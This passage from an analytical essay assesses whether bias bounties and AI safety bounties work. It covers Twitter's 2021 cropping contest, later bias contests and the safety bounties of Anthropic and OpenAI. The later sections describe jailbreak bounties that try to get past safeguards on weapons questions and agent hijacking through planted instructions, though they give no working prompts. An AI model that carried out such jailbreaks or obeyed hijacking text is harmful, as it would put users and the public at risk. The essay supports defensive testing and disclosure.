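| Bank, 1 in 50 chance of a fine | $24,500 | $9,500 | $15,000 |

These figures are invented, apart from the cost of a breach, but the difference between the cases is probably realistic. The bank's calculation includes customers' losses, such as a missed rent payment or a bounced cheque, only if they lead to lost business or a penalty.

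A security vulnerability does no harm until somebody exploits it. A study of the bounties for the Chromium and Firefox browsers therefore argues that the value of a report depends partly on how likely an attacker was to find the flaw before the company's own staff did. A bank's biased software, by contrast, harms customers every day it runs, without any attacker. The harm is certain, but its cost to the bank depends on whether somebody can prove it and has the power to impose a penalty. A report might even increase that cost, because a bank that has read an analysis of its error rates can no longer claim ignorance.

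Kayser-Bril's main argument was that neither customers nor regulators make bias expensive. He cited Deborah Raji, a Mozilla Foundation fellow who had co-written *Actionable Auditing*. She had told ZDNet that the people affected by algorithmic bias are often not paying customers. For example, people whom police misidentify with facial recognition software did not buy it and cannot take their business elsewhere. Security is different because users who doubt that their data is safe will leave a platform (Wachs 2022).

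Kayser-Bril wrote that discrimination is illegal but the agencies responsible for enforcing the law had too little money and could not assess algorithms. He saw some progress in the European Union, where France had set up PEReN, a group of about twenty people, including software engineers, to help its regulators examine digital services. But he thought companies were deploying new algorithms much faster than regulators were learning to inspect them.

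His argument does not rule out bias bounties, because regulators can change what bias costs. They had already done this for security. Companies must by law disclose data breaches, as he noted, and this gives them a reason to prevent breaches. The security market that proponents wanted to copy is therefore partly a product of law. In the invented bank's case, regular inspections that raised the chance of a fine from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 would make the report worth buying, since the break-even point is 1 in 200. Elazari Bar On had reached the same conclusion in 2018.

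There is a little evidence that regulation has this effect. Communications of the ACM reported a forecast by the research firm Forrester that about half a dozen companies would launch AI bias bounties within the year, mainly in financial services, because the industry is highly regulated. An executive quoted in the same article said his firm's bias bounty work had been in private programmes for financial, social media and retail companies. The forecast is hard to check because the later search by Kucenko and colleagues would have missed a private programme at a bank.

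### Companies can fix what people report

Brundage and colleagues did not assume that bias would be as easy to fix as a security vulnerability. They suggested that companies might need to handle bias and safety problems separately, because the two have different causes and remedies.

Raji told ZDNet that finding algorithmic bias could force a company to redesign the whole engineering process behind a product, or even take the product off the market. She remembered Amazon's response to the audit of its facial recognition software as "incredibly hostile and defensive". She still saw a lot to copy in security, where researchers had spent decades agreeing on how to report a flaw and how long to wait before publishing it. People who found bias in an algorithm instead wrote an article or a tweet and hoped it would spread. But Raji expected companies to cooperate only under "regulation or extreme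 public pressure".

Her research was part of an Algorithmic Justice League project first called the Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty Project. The organisation later renamed it Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH), by which time its scope was much wider than bounties. Joy Buolamwini, Sasha Costanza-Chock and Camille François led the team, which planned to study bounties alongside audits, education and coordinated disclosure of bias. They also wanted to help people already harmed, such as a teacher who loses her job after an automated tool rates her poorly and cannot know or prove that bias was the cause. They considered passing reports of harm to journalists, lawyers or community organisers as well as to companies. At Mozilla Festival's *Hunting Biased Algorithms* (2021), Raji and François discussed whether bias bounties could become as mainstream as bug bounties.

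The facial-analysis companies' experience shows that developers can fix some bias within months, at least when a product performs badly for a group they had neglected. Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, proposed a way to automate such repairs. Participants identify a group of people for whom a model performs badly and submit a better way of making predictions for that group, and an algorithm builds the improvement into the model.

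Suppose somebody finds a rule that catches just as much fraud but wrongly freezes only 3 per cent of honest accounts in group B instead of 8 per cent. If the bank uses the new rule for group B and keeps the old one for group A, wrongly frozen accounts fall from 260 to 210, and nobody in group A is worse off. Globus-Harris and colleagues proved that, under their method, improving accuracy for one group never has to reduce accuracy for another group or overall. The process ends when the model is as accurate as possible or when participants can find no further improvements.

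This is an elegant way to fix bias, but only bias that consists of avoidable errors. Even the most accurate model possible may make more mistakes about one group than another, for example because the available data are less informative about the first group. Participants also need data and some skill at building models, so a customer with a frozen account could not take part. If the groups are defined by race or sex, using a different rule for each could itself break discrimination law.

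The inequality should also include the cost of the repair. The shop's repair would take an engineer an afternoon, which is too little to change the result. If the bank had to spend $50,000 retraining its software, buying and acting on the report would cost $59,500. Even a 1 in 50 chance of a fine would not justify that, because the chance would have to be about 1 in 18. A company that bought the report but left the software alone would save the cost of the repair, but it would still face the possible loss.

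Companies also need staff who can decide how to respond to reports. The AJL concluded in 2022 that organisations need "digestive systems" to prioritise, assess and act on reports of algorithmic harm, and that bounties are only one part of the longer process by which companies learned to make software secure. If nobody at a bank is responsible for the fairness of its fraud software, even an excellent report could go unaddressed.

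### Which assumptions carry over

The assumption about pay carries over best from security. Modest rewards should be enough for people who stumble on bias, and larger ones should attract skilled auditors if enough companies offer them. More searchers will also find more bias in systems that outsiders can run. But where the evidence is in private records, as at the bank, more searchers won't find more bias unless they pool what they know or the company opens its data.

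The assumption that companies will buy reports because flaws cost them money depends on legal backing. In many cases, the assumption that they will fix the flaws they learn about does too. Some fixes cost far more than the reward, and a company has little reason to withdraw a profitable product if the people it harms are not its customers.

Hackers' willingness to report security flaws to companies does not show that people who find bias will do the same. Hackers were choosing between a legal sale, an illegal one and the risk of a lawsuit. People who find bias can publish for free, and publishing worked for facial analysis.

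## The first trial: Twitter's 2021 image-cropping contest

Twitter, now called X, ran the first bias bounty in the summer of 2021. For one week it let outsiders examine the software that cropped photos in users' feeds, and it offered $7,000 in prizes for the best evidence that the software harmed people.

Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's machine learning ethics team, proposed the contest. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes*, she got the idea about three years earlier at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. That would be 2018, the year of Elazari Bar On's and Rubinovitz's articles, and before Brundage and colleagues published their 2020 report. They thanked Chowdhury in it, and one of them, Ariel Herbert-Voss of OpenAI, was a judge in the contest. So some of the same people were involved in the proposal and the trial, although Twitter (2021) named only the security field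 as its inspiration when it announced the contest.

### The complaints and Twitter's own study

Twitter had cropped photographs automatically since January 2018 so that pictures of different shapes would fit into the feed. It used a saliency model, which is software that predicts where people will look first in a picture. Twitter trained the model on recordings of eye movements. The model scored each point on a grid over the picture, and Twitter centred the crop on the highest-scoring point. If two people stood far apart in a photograph, the preview might show only one of them.

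In September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, noticed that Twitter's preview of a picture of himself and a Black colleague showed only his own face. His post spread over a weekend, and thousands of people reacted to it or ran their own tests. Some combined pictures of Barack Obama and the white senator Mitch McConnell, and the preview left out Obama. One user ran a more careful test with 92 pairs of faces on a plain white background, and the preview showed the Black face more often. Twitter apologised. In a statement that skimmth.is reprinted, it said that it had tested the model before release and found no racial or gender bias, but that it clearly had more analysis to do.

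Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, who worked at Twitter, published that analysis the following May in *Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021). They collected photographs of celebrities from Wikidata, a public database that records many people's gender and ethnic group. To compare two groups, they picked one photograph at random from each, joined them side by side and recorded which person the model's highest score fell on. They did this 10,000 times for each comparison. If the model treated the groups alike, the highest score would fall on each group about half the time.

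Twitter summarised the results as differences from that 50 per cent mark. Women had an advantage of 8 percentage points over men, which means they won about 58 pairs in every 100. White people won 54 in 100 against Black people. White women won 57 in 100 against Black women, and white men won 52 in 100 against Black men. The largest gap was between white women and Black men, with white women winning more than 63 in 100. Some journalists misread these figures. Sims (2021), in *Twitter's image crop algorithm prefers younger, lighter, more feminine faces, study finds*, wrote that the study showed a preference for women "eight percent of the time".

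Yee and colleagues then scored each photograph separately instead of joining the pair first. The gap between men and women remained, but the racial gap shrank among women, and among men it reversed in favour of Black men. The model's scores therefore depended on the whole picture, not just the face. They suggested that the model responds to contrast. Most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, against which light skin stands out. This would also explain why the user who tested faces on a white background got the opposite result. Yee and colleagues called the explanation speculative and added that it would not excuse the disparity.

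Users had also complained that the software sometimes cropped women's photographs to the chest or legs. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, and found that the crop missed the head in at most three from each group. In those cases, the model had given its highest score to something like the number on a sports shirt. They warned that this check was preliminary. *Auditing Saliency Cropping Algorithms* (2022), a later outside audit, reported high rates of such crops on Twitter for full-length photographs of a woman in front of a backdrop covered in logos. The two results are compatible. If writing attracts the model's highest score, a logo beside a woman's hips can pull the crop down, and a small sample of celebrity portraits may contain few such pictures.

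Yee and colleagues recommended that Twitter stop using the model for cropping, both because of the gaps they had measured and because even a model that treated every group equally would still decide how people appeared in their own posts. Twitter had begun testing uncropped photographs on phones in March 2021 and made them standard there in May. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* concluded that how to crop an image "is a decision best made by people". The company was still using the model on its website and for photographs of unusual shapes when the contest opened.

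### Designing a contest in four weeks

Chowdhury had been impressed by Twitter's response to the complaints, but she disliked that users had done the testing without pay. She told Tech Brew that companies in general were "essentially getting free labor." After she joined Twitter, its chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal, approved a contest.

The organisers had little time. On 16 June 2021 the AI Village, a group of hackers and data scientists that holds events at DEF CON, was inviting proposals for the conference in early August. Chowdhury's team had until 16 July to get Twitter's decision. Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, had to settle terms with the legal, security and marketing departments and agree a contract with HackerOne. Some colleagues worried about exposing trade secrets, but this was easier to address because Twitter had already published the cropping code alongside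 its study in May.

Twitter kept the contest separate from its main security bounty programme, which did not cover reports of bias. Anyone with a HackerOne account could enter the contest between 30 July and 6 August. If somebody sent a bias report to the security bounty by mistake, Twitter would close it as "Not Applicable" and not count it as an entry.

Participants received the model and the code that used its scores to crop images. They could test as many pictures as they liked without posting on Twitter or creating the kind of fake accounts that had got auditors into legal trouble. Each entry had to include a written account of the harm and a link to the code and data the judges would need to reproduce it. Twitter wanted entries to add substantially to what Yee and colleagues had already found. It also asked entrants to grade their own work.

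### How the rubric worked

Yee, who helped run the contest, told Tech Brew that judging a security report is "pretty black-and-white", because a person either can break in or can't. People disagree about which harms count and what is fair. In Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias*, Chowdhury said the scoring rubric was the hardest part of the project. Researchers had published many classifications of harm, but she found very little that broke harms into separate items and gave each a value.

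Under the rubric, judges first gave each entry points for the type of harm it showed. Denigration, stereotyping and under-representation earned more than harm to someone's reputation, mental health or finances. Harm from ordinary photographs also earned more than harm that someone could cause on purpose with a doctored image. The judges then adjusted the score for several factors, including how severe the damage was, how many users it affected and how clear the evidence was. They also considered how likely the harm was if it came from ordinary photographs, or how little skill an attacker would need if it came from doctored ones. Creative entries earned extra credit.

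Anita Verő, a computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, entered *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, which used photographs from Dollar Street, a project that documents homes around the world and records each household's income. Verő tested 31 kinds of object, pairing pictures of each from the poorest and richest quarters of the collection. The crop tended to land on the richer household's belongings, such as detergent and shoes, but on the poorer household's floors, walls and ceilings. Verő thought the model responded to shiny things and logos in the first case and to clutter in the second.

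Verő claimed 20 points for stereotyping, 20 for under-representation, 15 for erasure and 8 for reputational harm, a total of 63. The factors were 1.2 for damage, 1.3 for the number of users affected, 1.3 for likelihood, 1.0 for justification and 1.5 for clarity. Verő added the factors to get 6.3 and multiplied that by 63, for a score of 396.9 before any credit for creativity.

This scoring gave entrants a strong incentive to list as many types of harm as they could defend. Verő ran one experiment and described its result as four types of harm. The same experiment, described only as stereotyping, would have scored 20 × 6.3, or 126. The judges could reject a claim, but Kucenko and colleagues note that Twitter did not publish the winners' scores, so outsiders can't tell how strict the judges were. The AJL called this a missed opportunity, because other organisations would find it harder to adopt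 a framework they had not seen in use.

The AJL also objected to giving extra points for the number of people affected. Its research director, Sasha Costanza-Chock, told Tech Brew that the rule would discourage researchers from looking for bias against small groups, which often suffer the worst harm. If Verő's arithmetic is right, the rule had little effect on the score. With a factor of 1.0 instead of 1.3 for users affected, Verő's total would have fallen by about 5 per cent, from 396.9 to 378. The rule may still have influenced what people chose to study, but some entrants looked at smaller groups, including veterans and people with disabilities.

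### The entries and the winners

When Williams went to bed on the last night of the contest, Twitter had received eight entries. By morning it had about four times as many. Her team had less than 48 hours to read and grade them before passing them to the judges. The judges were Herbert-Voss, Matt Mitchell of the Ford Foundation, Patrick Hall of the law firm Bnh.ai, and Peiter "Mudge" Zatko, a well-known hacker who had become Twitter's head of security. Having a Twitter executive on the panel created a weaker form of the conflict of interest that arises when a company judges reports about itself.

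The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. He used a program that generates realistic faces of people who do not exist. *Should Your Company Put a Bounty on Biased Algorithms?* (Halladay, 2022) reports that he altered 16 of these faces so that the cropping model gave each one a higher score. Sims reported that the higher-scoring face had lighter skin in 37 per cent of cases and more stereotypically feminine features in about a quarter. It looked younger or slimmer in 18 per cent.

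These percentages measure something different from those in Twitter's own study. Yee and colleagues measured how often one group was favoured over another, so 50 per cent meant equal treatment. Kulynych's figures give the share of faces for which a given change went with a higher score, so 37 per cent does not mean that darker faces were favoured the other 63 per cent of the time. The sample was 16 faces, so the percentages correspond to about six, four and three of them. Six out of 16 is consistent with a true rate from about 15 to 65 per cent, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

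Kulynych's method had an advantage over the celebrity photographs because he could compare two versions of the same invented person, whereas photographs of different people differ in lighting, pose and much else. He acknowledged several weaknesses, including that the faces had different backgrounds, which might have affected the scores, and that he alone judged which ones looked younger or more feminine.

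Twitter gave the second prize of $1,000 to HALT AI, a start-up from the University of Toronto. Its entry showed that in pictures of several people, the model rarely gave its highest score to someone with white hair. HALT AI also found that the software sometimes cropped people in wheelchairs out of group photographs, according to The Next Web's *Twitter’s image-cropping algorithm marginalizes elderly, disabled, and Arabic* (2021). The third prize, $500, went to Roya Pakzad, founder of Taraaz, an organisation that works on technology and human rights. Pakzad compared memes with English and Arabic text and found that the software was more likely to crop out the Arabic.

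Twitter also awarded two special prizes of $1,000. Vincenzo di Cicco, a software engineer, won the prize for the most innovative entry by showing that the crop more often landed on emoji with lighter skin tones. An anonymous entrant won the prize for the most generalisable entry by showing that adding a simple border around a picture prevents the crop. This was a workaround rather than evidence of bias, and anyone whose photographs Twitter kept cropping badly could have used it.

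HALT AI's finding on white hair partly repeated Kulynych's finding on age. A security bounty would probably have treated the overlapping part as a duplicate and paid only for the rest. Twitter could pay for both because the contest ranked entries. The overlap was useful because two teams had found the same bias using different methods. In Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*, Yee and a colleague, Irene Font Peradejordi, wrote that several other entries had found similar harms.

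One entry that won no money showed that the software focused on the last panel of a comic strip and so gave away the ending. The judges and Chowdhury's team disagreed over some entries, and they created honourable mentions for work that had scored poorly under the rubric but that they considered important. This suggests that the rubric missed some of what its designers valued, as might be expected of a first attempt that took a few weeks.

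### What the contest tested

Twitter's staff had spent about four months on their study, which covered only gender and race, and treated race as only Black or white. In a week, outsiders added evidence about age, weight, disability, language and income. Kayser-Bril reported that Kendra Clarke, a member of Twitter's ethics team, said at the awards ceremony that finding all of these biases "would have taken us a year". This supports the expectation that more people will find more problems in a system they can run.

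The new findings were less certain than those of Yee and colleagues, who compared thousands of random pairs. Kulynych told The Next Web that there had not been enough time for rigour. He thought this was good overall, because a company could learn of a possible harm early instead of leaving harmful software in use for years while researchers collected proof. That is reasonable if someone at the company then takes the time to check the findings. Twitter had little reason to do so for the cropping model, which it was already phasing out.

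The contest is a weak test of whether a bounty leads a company to fix a problem, because Twitter had decided what to do about its cropping software months before the first entry arrived. A report on the invented bank's fraud software, by contrast, could force the bank to choose between retraining the software and living with the bias. The contest did have some effect on how Twitter worked, since the company said it would use the rubric in its internal risk assessments and give more attention to harms of representation.

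The cropping model was also easy for Twitter to expose to scrutiny, because outsiders had already embarrassed the company over it and Twitter's own staff had published the flaws and the code. The AJL considered the model low-risk for these reasons. Kayser-Bril pointed out that anyone could have tested the cropping by posting pictures from a dummy account, and that this was not comparable to opening the software that ranks posts or matches users with advertisements. Twitter earns its money from those systems, and it declined to answer when he asked whether it planned to open them.

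Critics disagreed about how much access participants had. Kucenko and colleagues classify the contest as "open box", meaning that the company gave testers more access than the public normally gets. Paola Lopez, who wrote a conference paper about the contest, argued that participants could put in pictures and get back scores and crops but could not see why the model produced them. Both descriptions are fair. Participants could show that the model disadvantaged people with white hair by running it, but they could not establish the cause that way. Twitter wrote that the biases seemed to come from the eye-tracking data, which other companies also use, and participants had no easy way to check that.

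Lopez concluded more broadly that the contest helped Twitter to stabilise its position. Users had used the language of bias to resist the company, and in Lopez's view the company then used the same language to present itself as transparent while outsiders did much of the work. This criticism has some merit. Chowdhury wanted to stop companies from getting free labour, yet all but five of the 30 or so entrants received nothing. Madland and the other users who had exposed the problem in 2020, whom Rubinovitz had wanted to pay, also received nothing. But a company that wanted only good publicity could have stopped after apologising, and the contest brought Twitter more bad headlines. *Twitter's racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (Collier, 2021) reported that the software also tended to ignore people who wore headscarves.

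Kulynych had a different reservation, which was that a lot of technology causes harm by design. His example was software that spreads clickbait because clickbait keeps people on a site. A bounty hunter who reported this would be describing the product working as its owner intended. The cropping model was partly such a case, because it was built to predict what people look at and apparently learned their prejudices too. Twitter could remove it because users didn't need it.

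Chowdhury told Tech Brew that she would like the contest to become a permanent programme at Twitter, but said it would need a lot of investment. Kucenko and colleagues found no later public bias bounty by the company.

### Forrester's forecast and the programmes that followed

In November 2021, Forrester predicted that at least five large companies would offer bias bounties in 2022. It named Google and Microsoft as likely to do so and, according to RetailWire's *Companies place ‘bias bounties’ on AI algorithms* (2021), expected banks and healthcare companies to take part. The forecast seemed plausible at the time, since HackerOne told Halladay in January 2022 that "a handful" of technology companies on its platform were exploring bounties for flaws in AI systems.

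Halladay also found reasons for companies to hesitate. Peter Cassat, a lawyer, said that a company using another firm's software to recruit and promote staff might expose the supplier's confidential information or its own employees' data if it invited outsiders to look for bias. Twitter had faced neither problem, since it controlled the model and could release it without users' private information. The founder of a firm that lends to people with lawsuits said bounties would be premature while the firm was still improving its data.

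The best test of Forrester's forecast is the survey that Kucenko and colleagues published in October 2025. They screened all 216 results of their Google search and found five programmes, of which only Twitter's tested the organiser's own AI tool. The forecast therefore seems to have failed completely, at least for public programmes.

| Organiser | Year | What participants worked on | Prize money |
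|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 2021 | Twitter's own cropping model | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit | 2022 | Building a model to label generated faces | $16,000 |
| US Department of Defense | 2024 | An open-source language model | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, a bounty platform | 2024 | Language models chosen by its customers | Set by the customer |
| Humane Intelligence, a non-profit | 2024 | Data sets on three different subjects | $9,900 to $10,000 per contest |

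Even the figure of five depends on a loose definition. Bias Buccaneers gave participants 15,000 artificial face images and asked them to build software to label each face by skin tone, age and perceived gender. It scored entries partly on whether the software worked equally well for different groups. Participants were competing to build a fairer model, not to find bias in a product that people were using. One of Humane Intelligence's contests concerned extremist propaganda, and another concerned where to plant trees in India. Only its first contest paid people to write prompts that drew biased or false answers from language models.

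Three of the five programmes also came from the same small group of people. The founders of Bias Buccaneers had organised Twitter's contest, and Chowdhury went on to lead Humane Intelligence. The group had to continue its contests outside the large technology companies. Bugcrowd's service is closer to an ordinary commercial bounty and pays more for more severe bias, but it is private and invites only security researchers whom the company trusts.

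### The Defense Department's contest

The US Department of Defense ran the largest of the contests in early 2024 with the companies Bugcrowd and ConductorAI. For about six weeks, members of the public in the United States could question an open-source language model through a chat window and report answers that discriminated by age, gender, sexual orientation or another legally protected characteristic. The department wanted cases relevant to its own work.

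It offered $9,000 for first place, $5,000 for second and $2,000 for third. It also promised $250 to each participant who passed a qualifying stage, and the remaining $8,000 in the prize fund would have covered 32 of them. This partly answers the complaint about Twitter's unpaid entrants, because people who did competent work could earn a little without winning.

Keith Hoodlet, who won first place, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering with "yes, sir!". Anyone could repeat a test like this by typing the same questions, and the department said that participants did not need to know how to code, whereas Twitter's entrants had to supply working code. Still, Hoodlet was a security professional, and Kucenko and colleagues found that winners across the contests mostly had technical or quantitative backgrounds,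 often in AI.

The department was looking for bias in a model that someone else had built and anyone could download, so it could learn whether such models were safe to use in its offices without exposing a system of its own. It had announced the contest as the first of two, but Kucenko and colleagues could find no information about the second.

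## Safety bounties: what was proposed and what AI companies came to pay for

Public bias bounties stayed rare after Twitter's contest, but since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outsiders money for reports of safety problems in their models. They mostly pay people to show how someone could misuse or hijack a model, whereas the examples that Brundage and colleagues gave in 2020 concerned systems that might fail without being attacked.

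### Two safety claims that a bounty could test

Brundage and colleagues devoted one paragraph of their section on bounties to safety. Their two examples of claims to test were that a system explores safely and that it stays reliable when conditions change.

Safe exploration matters for systems that learn by trial and error. A robot being trained to move boxes around a warehouse tries moves more or less at random at first, and might drive at full speed past somebody's feet. The finished robot could be careful and still have injured someone while it was learning. The company might claim that its training method never lets the robot exceed walking pace within two metres of a person. A bounty hunter could test this by running the method repeatedly in a simulated warehouse, changing the layout each time, and a single run in which the robot broke the limit would refute the claim. But she would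 need the training method and enough computing power to run it many times, which is far more than companies usually give bounty hunters.

The hypothetical carmaker's pedestrian detector, which misses 20 in 100 pedestrians in snow, is an example of a system that fails when conditions change. If the carmaker claimed that the detector misses at most 3 in 100 pedestrians in any weather, a driver in northern Norway could refute the claim with footage of a few hundred pedestrians in snow. She would have to show that she had not picked only the worst clips, so the carmaker would need to publish rules for collecting footage before opening the bounty.

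Brundage and colleagues wanted better safety metrics, which would make such bounties easier to compare. Suppose each pedestrian appears in 50 frames of video, and a detector misses each one in 10 of those frames. A carmaker that counts only pedestrians the detector never spots would report a miss rate of zero, while one that counts frames would report 20 per cent. If both offered $5,000 to anyone who could show a miss rate above 5 per cent, only the second would have to pay. In 2020, developers had put more effort into documenting bias than safety, and benchmarks for both were at an early stage.

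### Two precursors from 2018

The idea of paying for flaws in AI is slightly older than the bias proposals. In February 2018, three months before Elazari Bar On's article, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) included a short passage on "AI-Specific Exploit Bounties". It consists of three questions: whether existing security bounties would extend to AI, whether anyone should expect or encourage AI vendors to offer their own, and whether a government, charity or philanthropist could pay when a vendor would not or could not, for example for flaws in free machine learning software. Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, both later lead authors on the 2020 report, had chaired a workshop in Oxford in 2017 on how people might use AI to do harm.

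*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* left all three questions open. It also raised the questions of whether researchers should report AI flaws confidentially before publishing them and what the AI equivalent of a software patch would be. It suggested that people might do better to presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure, which would make private warnings pointless.

The passage deals with flaws that an attacker could exploit, so it is closer than the 2020 examples to what companies later paid for. Its idea of a third-party bounty has a modern counterpart in 0DIN, which is run by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. According to Longpre and colleagues, 0DIN is a bug bounty platform for AI that takes reports about any company's system and coordinates with the company affected.

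The other precursor is a contest that researchers at Google Brain designed with Paul Christiano of OpenAI. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed paying people to break other people's claims of reliability. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has chosen or altered to cause a model to make a mistake. Defenders would submit a model that looked at a picture and answered "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". Attackers would get the model and its source code, and would win a small prize for finding a picture that the model confidently got wrong and that at least three human judges agreed was clearly a bird or a bicycle. Half of the prize money would go to attackers and the other half to the first defence to survive 90 days.

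Because models could abstain, the contest was relevant to accidents as well as attacks. Brown and colleagues argued that a model that never makes confident mistakes would protect people against both. If the carmaker's detector could hand control to the driver when its confidence was low in snow, failing to detect pedestrians would be much less dangerous. To stop defenders from winning with a model that always abstained, the rules required each model to answer correctly on 80 per cent of a set of ordinary pictures.

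Several rules would have addressed the concerns that Brundage and colleagues later raised about evidence. Attackers would have full access, the organisers would publish every attack at the end of the week, and the judges would not work for the defender. A team could also put up the attackers' prize for its own model and get the money back if nobody broke it. How well this shows confidence in the model depends on the size of the stake relative to the defender's prize. If a team stakes $1,000 for a chance at a $50,000 defender's prize, staking is worthwhile when the team thinks its model has more than about a 2 per cent chance of surviving, so even a team with little faith in its model might do it.

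Before opening the contest, the organisers planned a warm-up against three fixed attacks. They built a deliberately worthless defence that stopped two of them completely, to show that a model can pass a known list of tests and still be unreliable. The contest used pictures of birds and bicycles, which made judging easier than it would be for most products, because people rarely disagree about whether a picture shows a bicycle but often disagree about whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

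### The invitation-only programmes

When Anthropic announced its programme on 8 August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in its chatbot's outputs, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic ran the programme with HackerOne, by invitation only, and said it planned to expand access later. It sought "universal jailbreaks", which it defined as ways of getting past a model's safeguards that worked on a set number of specific harmful questions. The priorities were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Anthropic tests its "next-generation system for AI safety mitigations"* reported rewards of up to $15,000 and access to safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released.

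In one test of this kind, participants had two months to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions while a prototype safeguard tried to block the answers. A jailbreak counted only if it produced detailed answers to all ten. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports 183 active participants who spent more than 3,000 hours in total, or about 16 hours each. Few bounties publish such figures. If, as assumed earlier, each participant had an independent 2 per cent chance of finding an existing flaw, all 183 would miss it only about 2.5 per cent of the time. But the participants probably shared many techniques, so their searches were not fully independent.

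Anthropic kept its May 2025 follow-up invitation-only so that it could respond quickly to submissions, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). On 22 May it moved the participants to a new programme for its Claude Opus 4 model. The later rules, in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, add the aims of testing whether the company's monitoring detects jailbreaks and giving people one legitimate place to report jailbreaks that are already public.

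OpenAI's biology bounties follow a similar design. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer ten questions about biological and chemical safety, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. Applications opened on 25 August 2025 and testing began on 16 September. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) took applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026. It kept the top prize but cut the questions to five, dropped the fixed $10,000 prize, and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In both programmes, OpenAI invited specialists it trusted and vetted other applicants.

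These programmes have the precise rules that the 2020 report recommended, but they are not the public bounties it proposed. Both OpenAI programmes put every prompt, answer, finding and message under a non-disclosure agreement. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a working jailbreak for questions about biological weapons could help somebody build such a weapon. But OpenAI could publish how many people took part, how long they spent and whether anyone won, without revealing any prompts.

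### OpenAI's public programme

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty to the public on 25 March 2026. Until then, it had directed people with complaints about a model's behaviour to a form, without paying them. The programme is for problems that pose "meaningful abuse and safety risks" but don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability, and OpenAI (2026) lists three categories of them.

The most novel category covers agents, AI systems that act for a user, for example by browsing the web or reading email. OpenAI pays for reports that an attacker's text can hijack someone else's agent at least half the time, making it do something harmful or leak the user's private information. The category also includes agents that do forbidden things on OpenAI's website on a large scale, and other potentially harmful actions if the reporter shows that material harm is plausible. Another category covers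 leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, including how its models reason. The last covers ways to get around account controls, such as evading a ban or the checks against automated use.

The 50 per cent rule keeps triagers from chasing flukes, which are rarely a problem with ordinary software. Changing a digit in the online shop's web address shows a stranger's invoice every time, but a model can respond differently to the same text. But the rule also means that OpenAI may not pay for a hijack that works one time in ten, even though an attacker who got 10,000 agents to read the same text would take over about 1,000 of them. A threshold that took account of how easily an attacker can repeat the attempt would be a better guide to the danger.

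OpenAI excludes ordinary jailbreaks from the programme, such as those that make a model use rude language or repeat information that anyone could find with a search engine. It leaves more serious content to private campaigns such as the biology bounties. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the programme runs on Bugcrowd and pays up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, for high-severity problems that are consistently reproducible and come with clear recommended steps for addressing them. The maximum is under a third of the top biology prize, but far more people can try for it.

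### Paying for problems that nobody can fix

OpenAI may still reward a report outside its listed categories if it identifies a direct path to user harm and "actionable, discrete remediation steps". ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* describes a similar condition for the programme as a whole and quotes OpenAI as saying that it rewards bug fixes and "cannot reward requests for general product improvements".

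OpenAI's test is close to the opposite of Brundage and colleagues' suggestion that a developer might sometimes pay for information even without a fix. Under this test, the driver who discovered that the pedestrian detector fails in snow would probably earn nothing, because retraining the detector is more like a general product improvement than a discrete step.

OpenAI has understandable reasons for requiring a remedy. Language models make so many mistakes that a company willing to pay for any of them could receive endless reports, and a reward is more likely to lead to a safer product if the report includes a remedy. But outsiders cannot see a model's training data or change how the company trains it, so the remedies they can propose will mostly concern the software around the model. A reporter can recommend that an agent ask for confirmation before it sends an email, but can't say how to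 train a model that can never be hijacked. The rule therefore favours problems that are easy to fix, which are not necessarily the most dangerous ones.

Information about a flaw can also be useful without a fix. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a company could use a report to decide whether to pause a model's deployment. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a workshop report, records a participant's suggestion that companies tell users about inherent flaws so that users can protect themselves. The participants also discussed why coordinated disclosure is difficult for such flaws. If there will never be a patch, it is unclear how long a researcher should keep the flaw secret.

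Jailbreak bounties are a partial exception to the demand that reported problems be fixable. Nobody knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks, but Anthropic and OpenAI pay for reports of some jailbreaks because they could cause great harm. Anthropic can at least use each report to improve the separate system that screens for dangerous content.

### Google, Microsoft and the wider industry

Other companies' rules also favour flaws that resemble security problems. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They found no reporting channel at 36 per cent of the vendors, and only 48 mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how many times these policies accepted or excluded some of the main types of flaw.

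| Type of problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Hijacking a model with planted instructions (prompt injection) | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

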